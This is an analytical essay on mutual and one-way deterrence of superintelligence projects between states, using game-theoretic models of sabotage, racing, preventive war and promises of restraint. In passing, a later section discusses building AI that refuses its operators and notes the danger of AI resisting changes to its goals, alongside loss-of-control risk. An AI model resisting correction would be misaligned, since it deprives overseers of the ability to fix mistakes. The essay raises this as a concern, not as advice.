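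Better defences against sabotage could make deterrence less stable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see a benefit in mutual deterrence because it slows both countries' AI work, while a race speeds it up. But they expect deterrence to become dangerously unstable if AI projects become very resistant to covert sabotage, because only the threat of missile attack would remain. Each state would then have to choose between letting its rival proceed and openly attacking a nuclear power.

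### Holding back or losing the project

The most damaging objection to the third premise comes from a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that even a credible threat of a maiming attack might not deter a rival, because the rival would lose essentially the same thing, its AI programme, whether it stopped work itself or was attacked. If it continued racing, it might keep the programme.

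A simple calculation shows what the premise requires. It is an illustration and not part of the MAIM proposal. Let *G* be what a state gains, compared with holding back, if it races and succeeds. Let *L* be what it loses, again compared with holding back, if sabotage disables its project. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage succeeds. The expected value of racing, compared with holding back, is

(1 − *s*)*G* − *sL*

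The threat deters the state when this is negative, which means when

*s* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

| Gain from success (*G*) | Extra loss if disabled (*L*) | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | More than 67% |
| 100 | 5 | More than 95% |
| 10 or 100 | 0 | More than 100%, which is impossible |
| 100 | 100 | More than 50% |

The numbers are only illustrative. In this example, the more a government would gain from success, the more likely sabotage must be to work in order to deter it. If success would bring lasting dominance, sabotage must be almost certain to work. The third row illustrates the RAND objection that a government loses nothing by trying if being sabotaged is no worse for it than stopping, even when sabotage is certain to work.

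Threatening things other than the AI project, as the upper rungs of the escalation ladder do, could make *L* larger, though such threats are harder to believe. In the last row of the table, a large enough punishment deters even when sabotage is only slightly more likely to work than to fail. The table assumes that the punishment comes only if the sabotage works. Abecassis expects MAIM to need these broader threats, because denial alone looks too weak against a prize this large, but warns that they carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

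Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection by arguing that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to build superintelligence at any cost. Early sabotage would still show the rival how far other states were prepared to go. If those states threatened the harshest attacks against a recursion, the rival would have a reason to choose a less dangerous method. It would also have to divert money from research to defences. And if it hardened its project in defiance of every warning, other governments would know what it intended and could justify sterner measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a real government would carry on under these conditions.

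Slowing or redirecting a race is a smaller achievement than preventing one. But their point about recursion suggests a better answer to the RAND objection than the one they give. The objection assumes that holding back means giving up the whole programme. A state that gives up only fully autonomous AI research keeps its data centres, companies and current models, and could lose all of these in an attack. *L* is then well above zero. *G* is also smaller, because the alternative to a recursion is slower progress rather than a complete halt.

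A narrow red line is also the hardest to monitor. Abecassis's earlier line would be easier to monitor, but a state that kept to it would have to give up much of its advanced AI, so holding back would again leave it nearly as badly off as being sabotaged. Much of the disagreement about MAIM is about whether any red line can be both visible enough to enforce and narrow enough for states to accept.

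False alarms also weaken the threat, because a government has less reason to hold back if it might be attacked anyway. In the first row of the table, a 20% chance of a mistaken attack, as harmful as a justified one, raises the required success rate from 67% to 73%.

The gain from racing also depends on what a government expects its rival to do. Suppose *L* is 5 and sabotage has an 80% chance of success. If Washington trusts Beijing to hold back, it might value a successful race at 10, and the threat of sabotage would deter it. If it thinks Beijing will win unless Washington gets there first, it might value success at 100, because success would also save it from domination. The same threat would then fail to deter it. Beijing faces the same choice. Two equal states with the same weapons and stakes could therefore both hold back or both race, depending only on what they expected of each other.

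These calculations assume that governments care only about average outcomes. Abecassis notes that states are often averse to risk, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment or starting a war might deter them even when the average outcome favours a gamble. But fear can also push leaders to gamble, especially if they believe they are in a crisis and will lose by waiting.

Delaney roughly estimates the chance that China will deter the United States. Besides the 70% chance that China will come to fear American superintelligence, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China will then act and a 60% chance that the United States will back down, for a combined chance of about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, and they cover only half of mutual deterrence, which would also require the United States to be willing and able to stop China.

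### Pressure to strike first

A standoff can also break down because one side feels that waiting is too dangerous. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They expect each country to watch the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, because neither could tell when the critical moment had come.

Mazarr, one of the three, later explained that nuclear stability in the Cold War rested on secure retaliation. Each side had weapons that would survive a first strike, so it could wait until it was sure. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose its chance to act. Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could probably block the attack. The rival therefore has a reason to act early, when its evidence is weakest.

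Arnold describes how this could spiral. Each government reasons that the other will attack if it thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, and concludes that it should attack first. Each knows the other is reasoning the same way, which makes waiting look even more dangerous.

The spiral assumes that attacking first would prevent the other side's attack, but Arnold doesn't examine this assumption. A nuclear first strike is tempting when it can destroy the enemy's missiles on the ground. Wrecking a rival's training cluster doesn't remove its hackers, its agents abroad or its missiles, so the rival can still wreck the attacker's cluster in return. The situation would be closer to the nuclear one if each state's cyberattacks came to rely on AI running in the same data centres as its main AI project, because striking first would then protect the attacker as well as set back the victim. States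 could reduce this danger by keeping their means of sabotage separate from the projects they expect a rival to attack.

Mistaken confidence could also start a conflict. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Both governments could then believe they had a good chance of winning.

Wildeford and Delaney make a broader comparison with nuclear deterrence. They list seven things that made it work:

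- a clear red line
- clear sight of an attack
- certainty about who attacked
- weapons that survive a first strike
- retaliation that is very likely to succeed
- weapons that are hard to lose control of
- a shared understanding of how it all works

In their judgement MAIM lacks the first three and the last, and the other three are uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence survived even when its assumptions, such as rational leaders and a secure second strike, came under strain. Since MAIM works by preemption, the items about retaliation and attribution don't apply to it. But any threat needs a line that the other side understands and a way to tell when someone has crossed it. The reply also doesn't address Mazarr's point about timing, which concerns the reward for acting early and would apply even if nuclear weapons had never existed.

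Because of this disagreement, Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable, while Mazarr would rather make them resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Mueller had co-written the RAND critique a year earlier.

### When equals race

These objections apply whether or not the two states are equally advanced. Models of AI races suggest that near-equality can itself be a problem, because neither state can count on winning if it moves slowly.

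*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a win achieved this way carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk. One of the two states still wins even if both pause, so "pausing" here is closer to developing AI slowly and safely than to giving it up.

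Four variables determine what the states do:

- *The capability gap* is how far the leading state is ahead, taking into account its computing power, research and economy.
- *The winner's advantage* runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- *The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* falls on both states, whoever built it. The authors measure it against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.
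- *Technological uncertainty* is how unsure the states are about whether they can build superintelligence and what it would take. When it is low, the state that is ahead nearly always wins.

There are four possible outcomes. In *Safe Harmony* both states pause. In *Preemption* both race, even if they know this may ruin them. In *Trust* each would pause if it could rely on the other to pause, but would race if the other raced. In *Subversion* the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees its one chance to overtake.

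The table below applies the formulas in the paper's appendix to a case where the winner's advantage is at its highest (1 in the paper's units) and uncertainty is low (0.1). The costs and odds are illustrative. The percentages are the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe | Equal states (50%) | Modest lead (75%) | Clear lead (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
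| 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both pause or both race | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues say that preemption dominates near parity, where the temptation to cut corners is strongest. In the table, at a cost of 2.5, two exactly equal states can both pause if they trust each other. If one has a modest lead, both race. The laggard races whatever the leader does because it would probably lose a safe contest, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause while the laggard races. If one has a clear lead, it can pause, and only the laggard races.

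At a cost of 5, equality is less stable than inequality. Equal states might still race out of mistrust, but a state with even a small lead pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival then prefers to pause too. So in the model, whether symmetry makes deterrence more stable depends on how bad the two governments think a loss of control would be.

Two other changes make pausing easier. Between equal states in the same example, the cost must exceed about 8.9 for each to pause regardless of what the other does. If technological uncertainty doubles, this threshold falls to about 2.2, because cutting corners improves a state's odds less. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the threshold falls to 5.9.

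The model doesn't include sabotage, so it can't show directly whether MAIM would work. Sabotage might matter most where equal states could either race or pause, because each would risk less by pausing if it knew it could stop a rival that broke its word. Where both would otherwise be certain to race, the threat would have to be strong enough to outweigh the attraction of winning, so the threshold for *s* applies again.

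The model also assumes that both states know exactly how large the gap is. Roussel and colleagues suspect, following earlier work, that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium stable in more cases. If they are right, better intelligence could make a moratorium less stable, a risk mostly overlooked in the MAIM debate. A government needs to see its rival's progress to enforce a red line, but learning that the rival is only just ahead may tempt it to race.

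### When both would suffer the catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues find that states become more willing to pause as the potential catastrophe becomes more severe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan assumes that whoever first deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI) gains almost complete dominance. In this scenario, two equal states are already racing, and each has to decide whether to deploy its system or let the other go first.

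The argument depends on who suffers if the system escapes control. A state that deploys first risks a catastrophe, but waiting exposes it to the same catastrophe when its rival deploys. Since the expected damage is the same either way, it doesn't affect the choice between deploying first and waiting.

Suppose AGI is worth 30 to whoever controls it, deploying it costs 10, the chance of keeping control is 50%, and each state would lose 40 in the catastrophe that follows a loss of control. Going first has an expected value of 15 − 20 − 10, or −15. Letting the rival go first has an expected value of −20, because the state shares the risk but gains nothing if the rival keeps control. Deploying is therefore rational, even though the expected result is a loss. If each state would lose 400 in a catastrophe instead, the two values are −195 and −200, and deploying is still better by the same margin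 of 5.

Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, a state will deploy first once AGI is worth more than 20, but it expects a loss from doing so until AGI is worth 60. With the larger catastrophe, the second threshold rises to 420 while the first stays at 20, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without deterring anyone.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. In that case waiting avoids the disaster, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive.

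The result depends on the race already being under way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also studies two equal countries, but lets each decide at the outset whether to speed up its work at the expense of safety. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since Abraham and colleagues describe governments choosing whether to start a race, while Tan's model takes the rival's acceleration as given. If Tan is right, two equal states have a better chance of restraining each other before either has committed to racing.

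The race is harder to stop when each government thinks it is more likely than its rival to keep AGI under control. Suppose each puts its own chance at 60% and its rival's at 40%. Each then has another reason to deploy first, which is to prevent a rival it considers less careful from doing so. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It equals the difference between the two chances multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do, so it is 8 when the harm is 40 and 80 when the harm is 400. The governments that most fear catastrophe would therefore be the most eager to deploy. Both governments can think themselves the safer one even if their laboratories are equally careful.

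Tan, like Roussel and colleagues, gives neither state a way to stop the other. This matters because the catastrophe is irrelevant to the choice only if the rival will deploy anyway. If a state could reliably disable its rival's system before deployment, waiting would offer some protection, and a larger catastrophe would again be a reason for restraint. In the first example, an 80% chance of successful sabotage would cut the expected damage from waiting from 20 to 4. Waiting, at −4, would then be better than deploying, at −15, provided the attack itself didn't start a war.

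## Leader and laggard: when one state is far ahead in AI

A state that has fallen far behind in AI can race harder, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model. It can also attack the leader's project while it still has the means. Bad intelligence makes a preventive attack more likely, but a widening gap can lead to conflict even between two governments that know everything about each other and would both prefer a peaceful settlement.

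### Why well-informed states can still fight

War between rational governments is puzzling, because it destroys things they could have shared. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville. If Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war, both countries would do better if Weakville handed over 80% of the expected spoils, because they would avoid the losses of fighting.

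*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may both prefer a bargain to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which is a *commitment problem*.

Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep treating its rival generously, hoping to avoid an attack in the meantime. But once it is stronger it will be able to demand more, and no higher authority can make it keep its promise. The rival foresees this and may fight while its chances are still good. This can happen even if neither government is greedy or mistaken, and in Fearon's model each understands the other's motives perfectly. The declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an invasion,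 because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power, which would let Russia press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have gained by promising to hold back there, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep the promise, so it wasn't worth making. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

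Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power has to be. In one of Powell's models, two patient states divide something valuable between them. If they fight, the winner gets all of it except a fraction *d*, which the war destroys. When the rising state's chance of winning is about to grow by an amount Δ, the other state prefers to fight now if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

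Suppose that each state would have a 50% chance of winning a war today and that war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. The laggard can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, from fighting now. If new AI later raises the leader's chance of winning to 90%, the leader can insist on 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which leaves the laggard 0.28. So the laggard fights now, even though a lasting even split would give each state 0.50. The leader would promise that split today, but it would have no reason to keep the promise later. If the leader's chance rose only to 70%, the laggard could expect 0.44 by waiting and would keep the peace.

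The cost of fighting matters as much as the shift in power. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift is large enough to justify it in this model. If it would destroy a twentieth, a rise of just over five percentage points is enough. Powell wasn't writing about AI, but the implication is that a laggard is more likely to choose an attack it thinks it can keep limited than an all-out war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same conclusion by another route. They argue that the option of a cyberattack or a conventional strike could make preventive action more likely, because it seems less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. (The comparison with Powell is imperfect. War settles the matter for good in the model, while sabotage may only delay it.)

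The speed of a power shift also matters, because a state that rises gradually can offset each small gain with a concession to its rival. An intelligence recursion could leave no time for this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House, Sarah Kreps nevertheless argues for rapid progress. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments are likely to misjudge each other, and that fast development would be safer if rivals could observe it. Observable development would reduce the problem of private information, but it could worsen the commitment problem, since seeing the leader's power rise quickly could persuade the laggard to attack.

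Superintelligence is an extreme case because it could make agreements with the leading state unenforceable. States normally have some reason to keep their agreements, since breaking a treaty may lose them trade and military partners. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone has a better than even chance of gaining that advantage. Other countries might welcome its superintelligence if they could be sure of keeping their independence and sharing the new wealth. Delaney thinks they would find that outcome far more attractive than risking nuclear war, but nobody knows how to give them that assurance.

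### The laggard's decision

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how much assurance a laggard would need. Suppose survival as an independent power is worth 1 to the laggard and subjugation is worth 0. Preventive action is worth 0.6, after allowing for the damage from retaliation and the chance that the attack fails. The expected value of waiting is 1 minus the chance of subjugation, so the laggard acts when it puts that chance above 40%.

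The chance of subjugation is the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage multiplied by the chance that the leader would then use that advantage against the laggard. If the leader has a 70% chance of gaining the advantage, the laggard waits only if it thinks the chance that the leader would use it is below about 57%. If the leader has a 50% chance of gaining the advantage, that threshold rises to 80%.

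The same calculation gives very different answers for different kinds of attack. The laggard prefers to act only if it thinks the probability that the leader would use its advantage is above a certain threshold, which the table shows for each kind of attack.

| Value of acting | Leader has a 90% chance of decisive advantage | 70% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (cheap and deniable sabotage) | More than 11% | More than 14% | More than 20% |
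| 0.6 | More than 44% | More than 57% | More than 80% |
| 0.2 (an attack likely to start a major war) | More than 89% | Never acts | Never acts |

A laggard may prefer to wait even when it thinks the leader would probably subjugate it, if it doubts that the leader will get the chance. It may also choose sabotage despite having a fairly good opinion of the leader, if it has little to lose by trying. A wide gap should therefore lead to covert attacks well before it leads to war.

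The example assumes the laggard decides only once. In practice, the value of acting would probably fall over time, because a leader with better AI could defend itself better. A laggard that could act next year on the same terms would wait and learn more about the leader's intentions. But if it expects the 0.6 to fall to 0.2, it may act on what it knows now.

There is little direct evidence about how governments would behave in this position. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the players didn't face the consequences of a real war. The leader might also have a motive to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals.

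### Delaney's three claims

Delaney estimates that China has about a 25% chance of deterring the United States. This figure combines the probabilities that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%), that it will then attack American AI projects (60%), and that the United States will then back down (60%). Delaney uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power.

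The main argument for the 70% is that automated research could turn a small lead into an unbeatable one. Delaney stresses that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not give the United States supremacy. Supremacy would depend on how far apart the two countries' capabilities are, so China has little to fear if it stays close behind. An American loss of control would be just as bad for China as American domination.

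The main objection is that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome China's nuclear weapons. China can cut its launch systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile at once, perhaps with tiny drones, would probably miss some, so dozens of warheads might survive. This is a good reason to doubt that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, but Delaney's claim is about what China will expect. The Perry World House collection points out that belief in a new capability can be as destabilising as the capability itself.

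The best reason to expect China to attack once it holds that belief is that it probably would not trust the United States. The United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it thought were challenging its core interests, and most countries will take great risks to protect their sovereignty. But China would also have to fear escalation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and AI is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it might look more aggressive than China intended. Delaney thinks an attack would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

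China might also doubt that the United States would use a decisive advantage against it. Delaney distinguishes this advantage from an *overwhelming* one, which would let the United States get its way with negligible loss or risk. With only a decisive advantage, subduing China could still divert resources from a booming American economy, end profitable trade and put some American cities at risk. In the earlier example, these drawbacks lower the chance that the United States would use its advantage, even without American goodwill.

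The United States might then back down. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that a settlement in which both countries survived as major powers would meet most American goals. China could make such a settlement easier to accept by limiting its own AI work too. But American leaders might press on because they saw concessions as weakness or had found ways to protect their projects. They might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

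On the same numbers, the other 75% of cases split three ways. In 30%, China never becomes frightened enough. In 28%, it does but fails to mount an effective attack. In the remaining 17%, China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. Delaney doesn't calculate this figure, which is the most worrying one. For every three cases in which a Chinese attack makes the United States back down, there are two in which it doesn't and the two countries may be heading for war.

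The three estimates also affect each other. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. A firm American threat of retaliation could therefore prevent an attack, but it would make it harder for American leaders to back down if China attacked anyway.

### Copying as an alternative to attacking

A laggard that can keep up by copying has much less reason to attack. Delaney gives this as one reason to doubt that China would attack. If progress is fairly slow, or if China can still steal model weights well into an intelligence recursion, the United States may never get far enough ahead to threaten China.

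In the earlier example, suppose theft would keep the laggard close enough half the time, which cuts the leader's chance of a decisive advantage from 70% to 35%. The laggard then prefers to wait even if it is certain the leader would use such an advantage against it, because a 35% chance of subjugation is below 40%.

According to Katzke and Futerman, rivals may keep pace with the leader's project if espionage works, and may attack it if espionage fails. Strict security might also mean concentrating the project in a few isolated places, where a single strike could do more damage. Similarly, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of either disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models.

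Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want American companies to adopt the strictest standard of cybersecurity. Weaker security would let China see what the companies were doing and, if necessary, sabotage it without using missiles. But the companies would lose valuable secrets, and criminals or other governments might also gain access to their systems.

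Copying may also stop working when the laggard most needs it. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States, because it has much less computing power. The problem would be worse during a recursion, because a stolen model might be out of date within weeks and the country with more chips could run more copies of it. A laggard that had relied on theft could then suddenly discover that it was no longer keeping up, and would have little time to decide whether to attack.

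### If China were ahead

Delaney doesn't estimate the probabilities for the case in which China leads. China might take the lead with a breakthrough that needed less computing power. Delaney mentions that doubts about today's language models might push Chinese researchers towards methods that need less of it.

The United States would probably be quicker than China to see a rival's lead as a mortal threat, because its leaders already describe AI as a race with a winner. Some American analysts want the government to prepare for espionage, cyberattacks and even strikes on Chinese data centres in case China gets close to AGI first. The United States could also do more than China against a rival without using nuclear weapons.

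If China were far ahead, the United States would have a better option than attacking: it could copy China's best model. The United States has several times as much computing power as China, so it could make better use of the model than its developers could. Chinese companies might even have published the weights, though they or their government would have good reason to stop once they had a decisive lead.

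It is harder to say whether China would back down. Delaney's case for American caution rests partly on public opinion and democratic accountability, which put less pressure on Beijing. But China's government could halt a project more easily if it wanted to. Delaney considers it somewhat accurate to treat China as a single decision-maker, whereas private companies make many of the important decisions in the United States. China would also face a country with several times as many nuclear warheads.

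If each country were behind by the same amount, the United States seems more able and perhaps more willing to attack than China would be, but also more able to catch up. Which mattered more would depend on whether the United States could copy China's work in time.

### Can the leader promise restraint?

Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, sorts the ways to avert a preventive strike into denial, punishment and reassurance. A leader can harden or hide its facilities so that an attack would probably fail (denial), or threaten to retaliate (punishment). Both make a strike less attractive to the laggard, while reassurance makes waiting more attractive by giving the laggard reason to think it would survive the leader's success.

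In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine reassurance in detail for the case where the United States leads. They define *trampling* as using a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival. *Restraint* means deciding not to pose that threat, even with AI that would make trampling easy. They argue that restraint would serve American interests because a preventive war would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won.

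A promise of restraint faces two obstacles:

- *The power-shift problem* is that the promise has to hold after the leader has become far more powerful. A penalty that would hurt it today might then be trivial, and its good behaviour today reveals little about what it would do without today's constraints. This is Fearon's commitment problem applied to superintelligence.
- *The type-shift problem* is that the leader's intentions may change. In game theory, a player's "type" is a set of characteristics that others can't observe, here how much the leader wants to trample its rivals. A new president may be more aggressive than the last, or the same president may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach.

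States usually try to make promises believable with *costly signals*, actions that convey information or change incentives because they cost something. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Building a base to defend an ally |
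| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Handing assets to a third party |

### What the signalling games prove

The paper's appendices test these signals in a simple game. The leader is either restrained and gains nothing from trampling the laggard, or aggressive and gains *V*<sub>D</sub>. Only the leader knows which it is. It sends a signal that reduces its payoff by *m*, and the laggard then decides whether to attack. If the laggard attacks, each side loses *c*. If it doesn't, the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage and then decides whether to trample the laggard. A trampled laggard loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*.

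Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs and instalment costs can't distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. Suppose trampling is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and the signal costs 60. The leader loses the 60 whether or not it tramples, so trampling still leaves it 100 better off. Its willingness to send the signal doesn't reveal its type either, because an aggressive leader gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. Any cost high enough to stop an aggressive leader from sending the signal would stop a restrained one too.

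Tying hands and reducible costs can keep the peace, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from trampling the laggard (*m* ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub>). If the gain is 100 and the penalty is 60, an aggressive leader makes the promise, waits until it is strong and then breaks it for a net gain of 40. If the penalty is 100 or more, the leader has nothing to gain and the laggard can safely wait. Both types of leader make the same promise, so the laggard never learns which type it faces, but it doesn't need to know because neither would trample it.

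The proofs allow one exception, in which only restrained leaders make the promise. An aggressive leader might fear that its rival would catch up if it left its advantage unused, and consider this at least as bad as an early war. If the penalty for breaking the promise is also large enough, the aggressive leader won't make it. The laggard could then trust any leader that made the promise, but there would be war whenever the leader was aggressive.

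A final appendix deals with changes of type. If a restrained leader has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive before it gains the advantage, the laggard keeps the peace only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>

With the numbers from the laggard's decision, the loss is 0.4 from preventive action and 1 from subjugation, so the laggard can tolerate up to a 40% chance that the leader will change. The formula assumes that a leader who turns aggressive will break the promise, but by the paper's earlier result, even that leader would keep it if the penalty were large enough. So the type-shift problem matters when the penalty is too small, or when a future government values domination more than expected.

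These results are discouraging for a leader that hopes to reassure its rivals with pledges and gestures. But in the games, the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage, and Patell and Guest think reassurance may be much easier in reality. A laggard may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the leader will get it, or that it would last. If the laggard in the example sees a 70% chance of such an advantage, it tolerates a 57% chance of aggression instead of 40%. Restraint can therefore work without fully convincing the laggard, as long as it brings the danger below the point at which attacking looks better.

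### From pledges to guarantees

The penalties that normally keep governments to their word look too small to bind a state that is far ahead in AI. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries could do little to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something by breaking its word, since it might rather be admired for its prosperity than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough to deter it.

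They suggest combining several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how an AI should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and Congress could claim a larger role in decisions to strike first. The details would matter. For example, a 2014 war powers bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and a sudden attack by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition. Some measures could backfire, since new rules for such weapons might suggest that the United States was about to have them.

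Many of these measures depend on a legislature that can oppose the government, so a Chinese leader who wanted to reassure the United States would have fewer to choose from. Patell and Guest leave other countries' options for future research.

A larger penalty might come from an escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. Fearon describes a similar practice in older European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains so that they had less reason to attack it. However, an escrow large enough to outweigh the gains from world domination may be more than any government would agree to, and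 a state with superintelligence might be able to take the chips back. It would at least have to strike its rival and the escrow at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

The most ambitious option is a *foreclosure guarantee*, which would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. The leader might build AI that lacked dangerous capabilities, or that refused to use them even when its operators asked. It might also build "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. If rivals could be sure the guarantee was real, it would solve the power-shift and type-shift problems, because the leader's wishes would no longer matter.

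Patell and Guest acknowledge that this is far away. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would need to verify the behaviour of every powerful system they knew about and be confident that no secret ones existed. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. It would also have to pass its restrictions on to any successor it helped build, and each successor would have to do the same. Making AI resist changes to its goals could itself be dangerous, because people might later need to correct a mistake.

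### The case against trusting assurances

Hendrycks and Khoja reject reassurance because "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them." They conclude that powerful countries will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

The signalling games support Hendrycks and Khoja about ordinary diplomacy. A public pledge or a gesture that required sacrifice wouldn't stop an aggressive state from breaking its word once it had a decisive advantage. But their conclusion goes further than their premise. A laggard that doesn't trust the leader still has to compare the risk of waiting with the risk of attacking a nuclear power, and partial assurances could change its decision. They would do more to prevent attacks that might start a major war than to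 prevent low-risk sabotage, which a laggard might choose even if it thought the leader was probably benign.

Hendrycks and Khoja's warning about loss of control is a stronger argument. Suppose the laggard in the example sees a 20% chance that the leader will lose control of its AI, with results as bad as subjugation. If the leader keeps control, it still has a 70% chance of a decisive advantage. The laggard now attacks if it puts the chance of the leader deliberately using that advantage above 36%, down from 57%. If it put the chance of losing control above 40%, it would attack even if it completely believed the leader's promises.

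## One-way deterrence: when only one state enforces the red line

In *one-way deterrence*, one state enforces a red line on another without accepting the same line itself. A state that leads in AI may want to stop its rival from catching up even if it won't promise restraint. For example, state A could threaten to sabotage any intelligence recursion in state B while leaving its own laboratories free to start one. B then has to fear sabotage if it races and A's superintelligence if it doesn't. Few writers have looked at this case directly, so most of the reasoning here is inferred from work on mutual deterrence, and the numbers in the examples are illustrative.

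### Unwilling or unable

The arrangement may be one-way by choice, if A refuses to accept the line and B, which could seriously damage A's project, doesn't think superintelligence is worth a confrontation. It may also be one-way because B's leaders want to stop A but can't, either because their hackers can't get in or because their spies wouldn't notice a recursion in time.

An outsider would see A race and B leave it alone whether B lacked the means to stop A or chose not to use them. But a choice can change much faster than a capability. If one alarming demonstration convinced B's leaders that superintelligence would be decisive, B could begin deterring A within weeks if it already had the means, but might need years if it first had to acquire them.

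The remedy also depends on whether B has the means to sabotage A. If it does, A can end the inequality by accepting the red line, and B can hold A to it by threatening sabotage. If it doesn't, A's acceptance is only a promise, and B has to decide whether to believe it.

B may also have little interest in what A forbids. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that artificial general intelligence is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. But it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. If China weren't racing to build it, an American threat would appear to work perfectly, but Washington wouldn't know whether the threat would hold once Chinese leaders changed their minds.

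### Unequal chances of sabotage

In the earlier example, a state gained 10 by racing successfully and lost an extra 5 if sabotage disabled its project, so sabotage had to be more than 67% likely to work in order to deter it. Now suppose that both states have these stakes, but A can disable B's project 90% of the time and B can disable A's only 40% of the time. Compared with holding back, racing is worth

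- to B: (0.1 × 10) − (0.9 × 5) = −3.5
- to A: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 5) = +4

So the threat of sabotage deters B and leaves A free.

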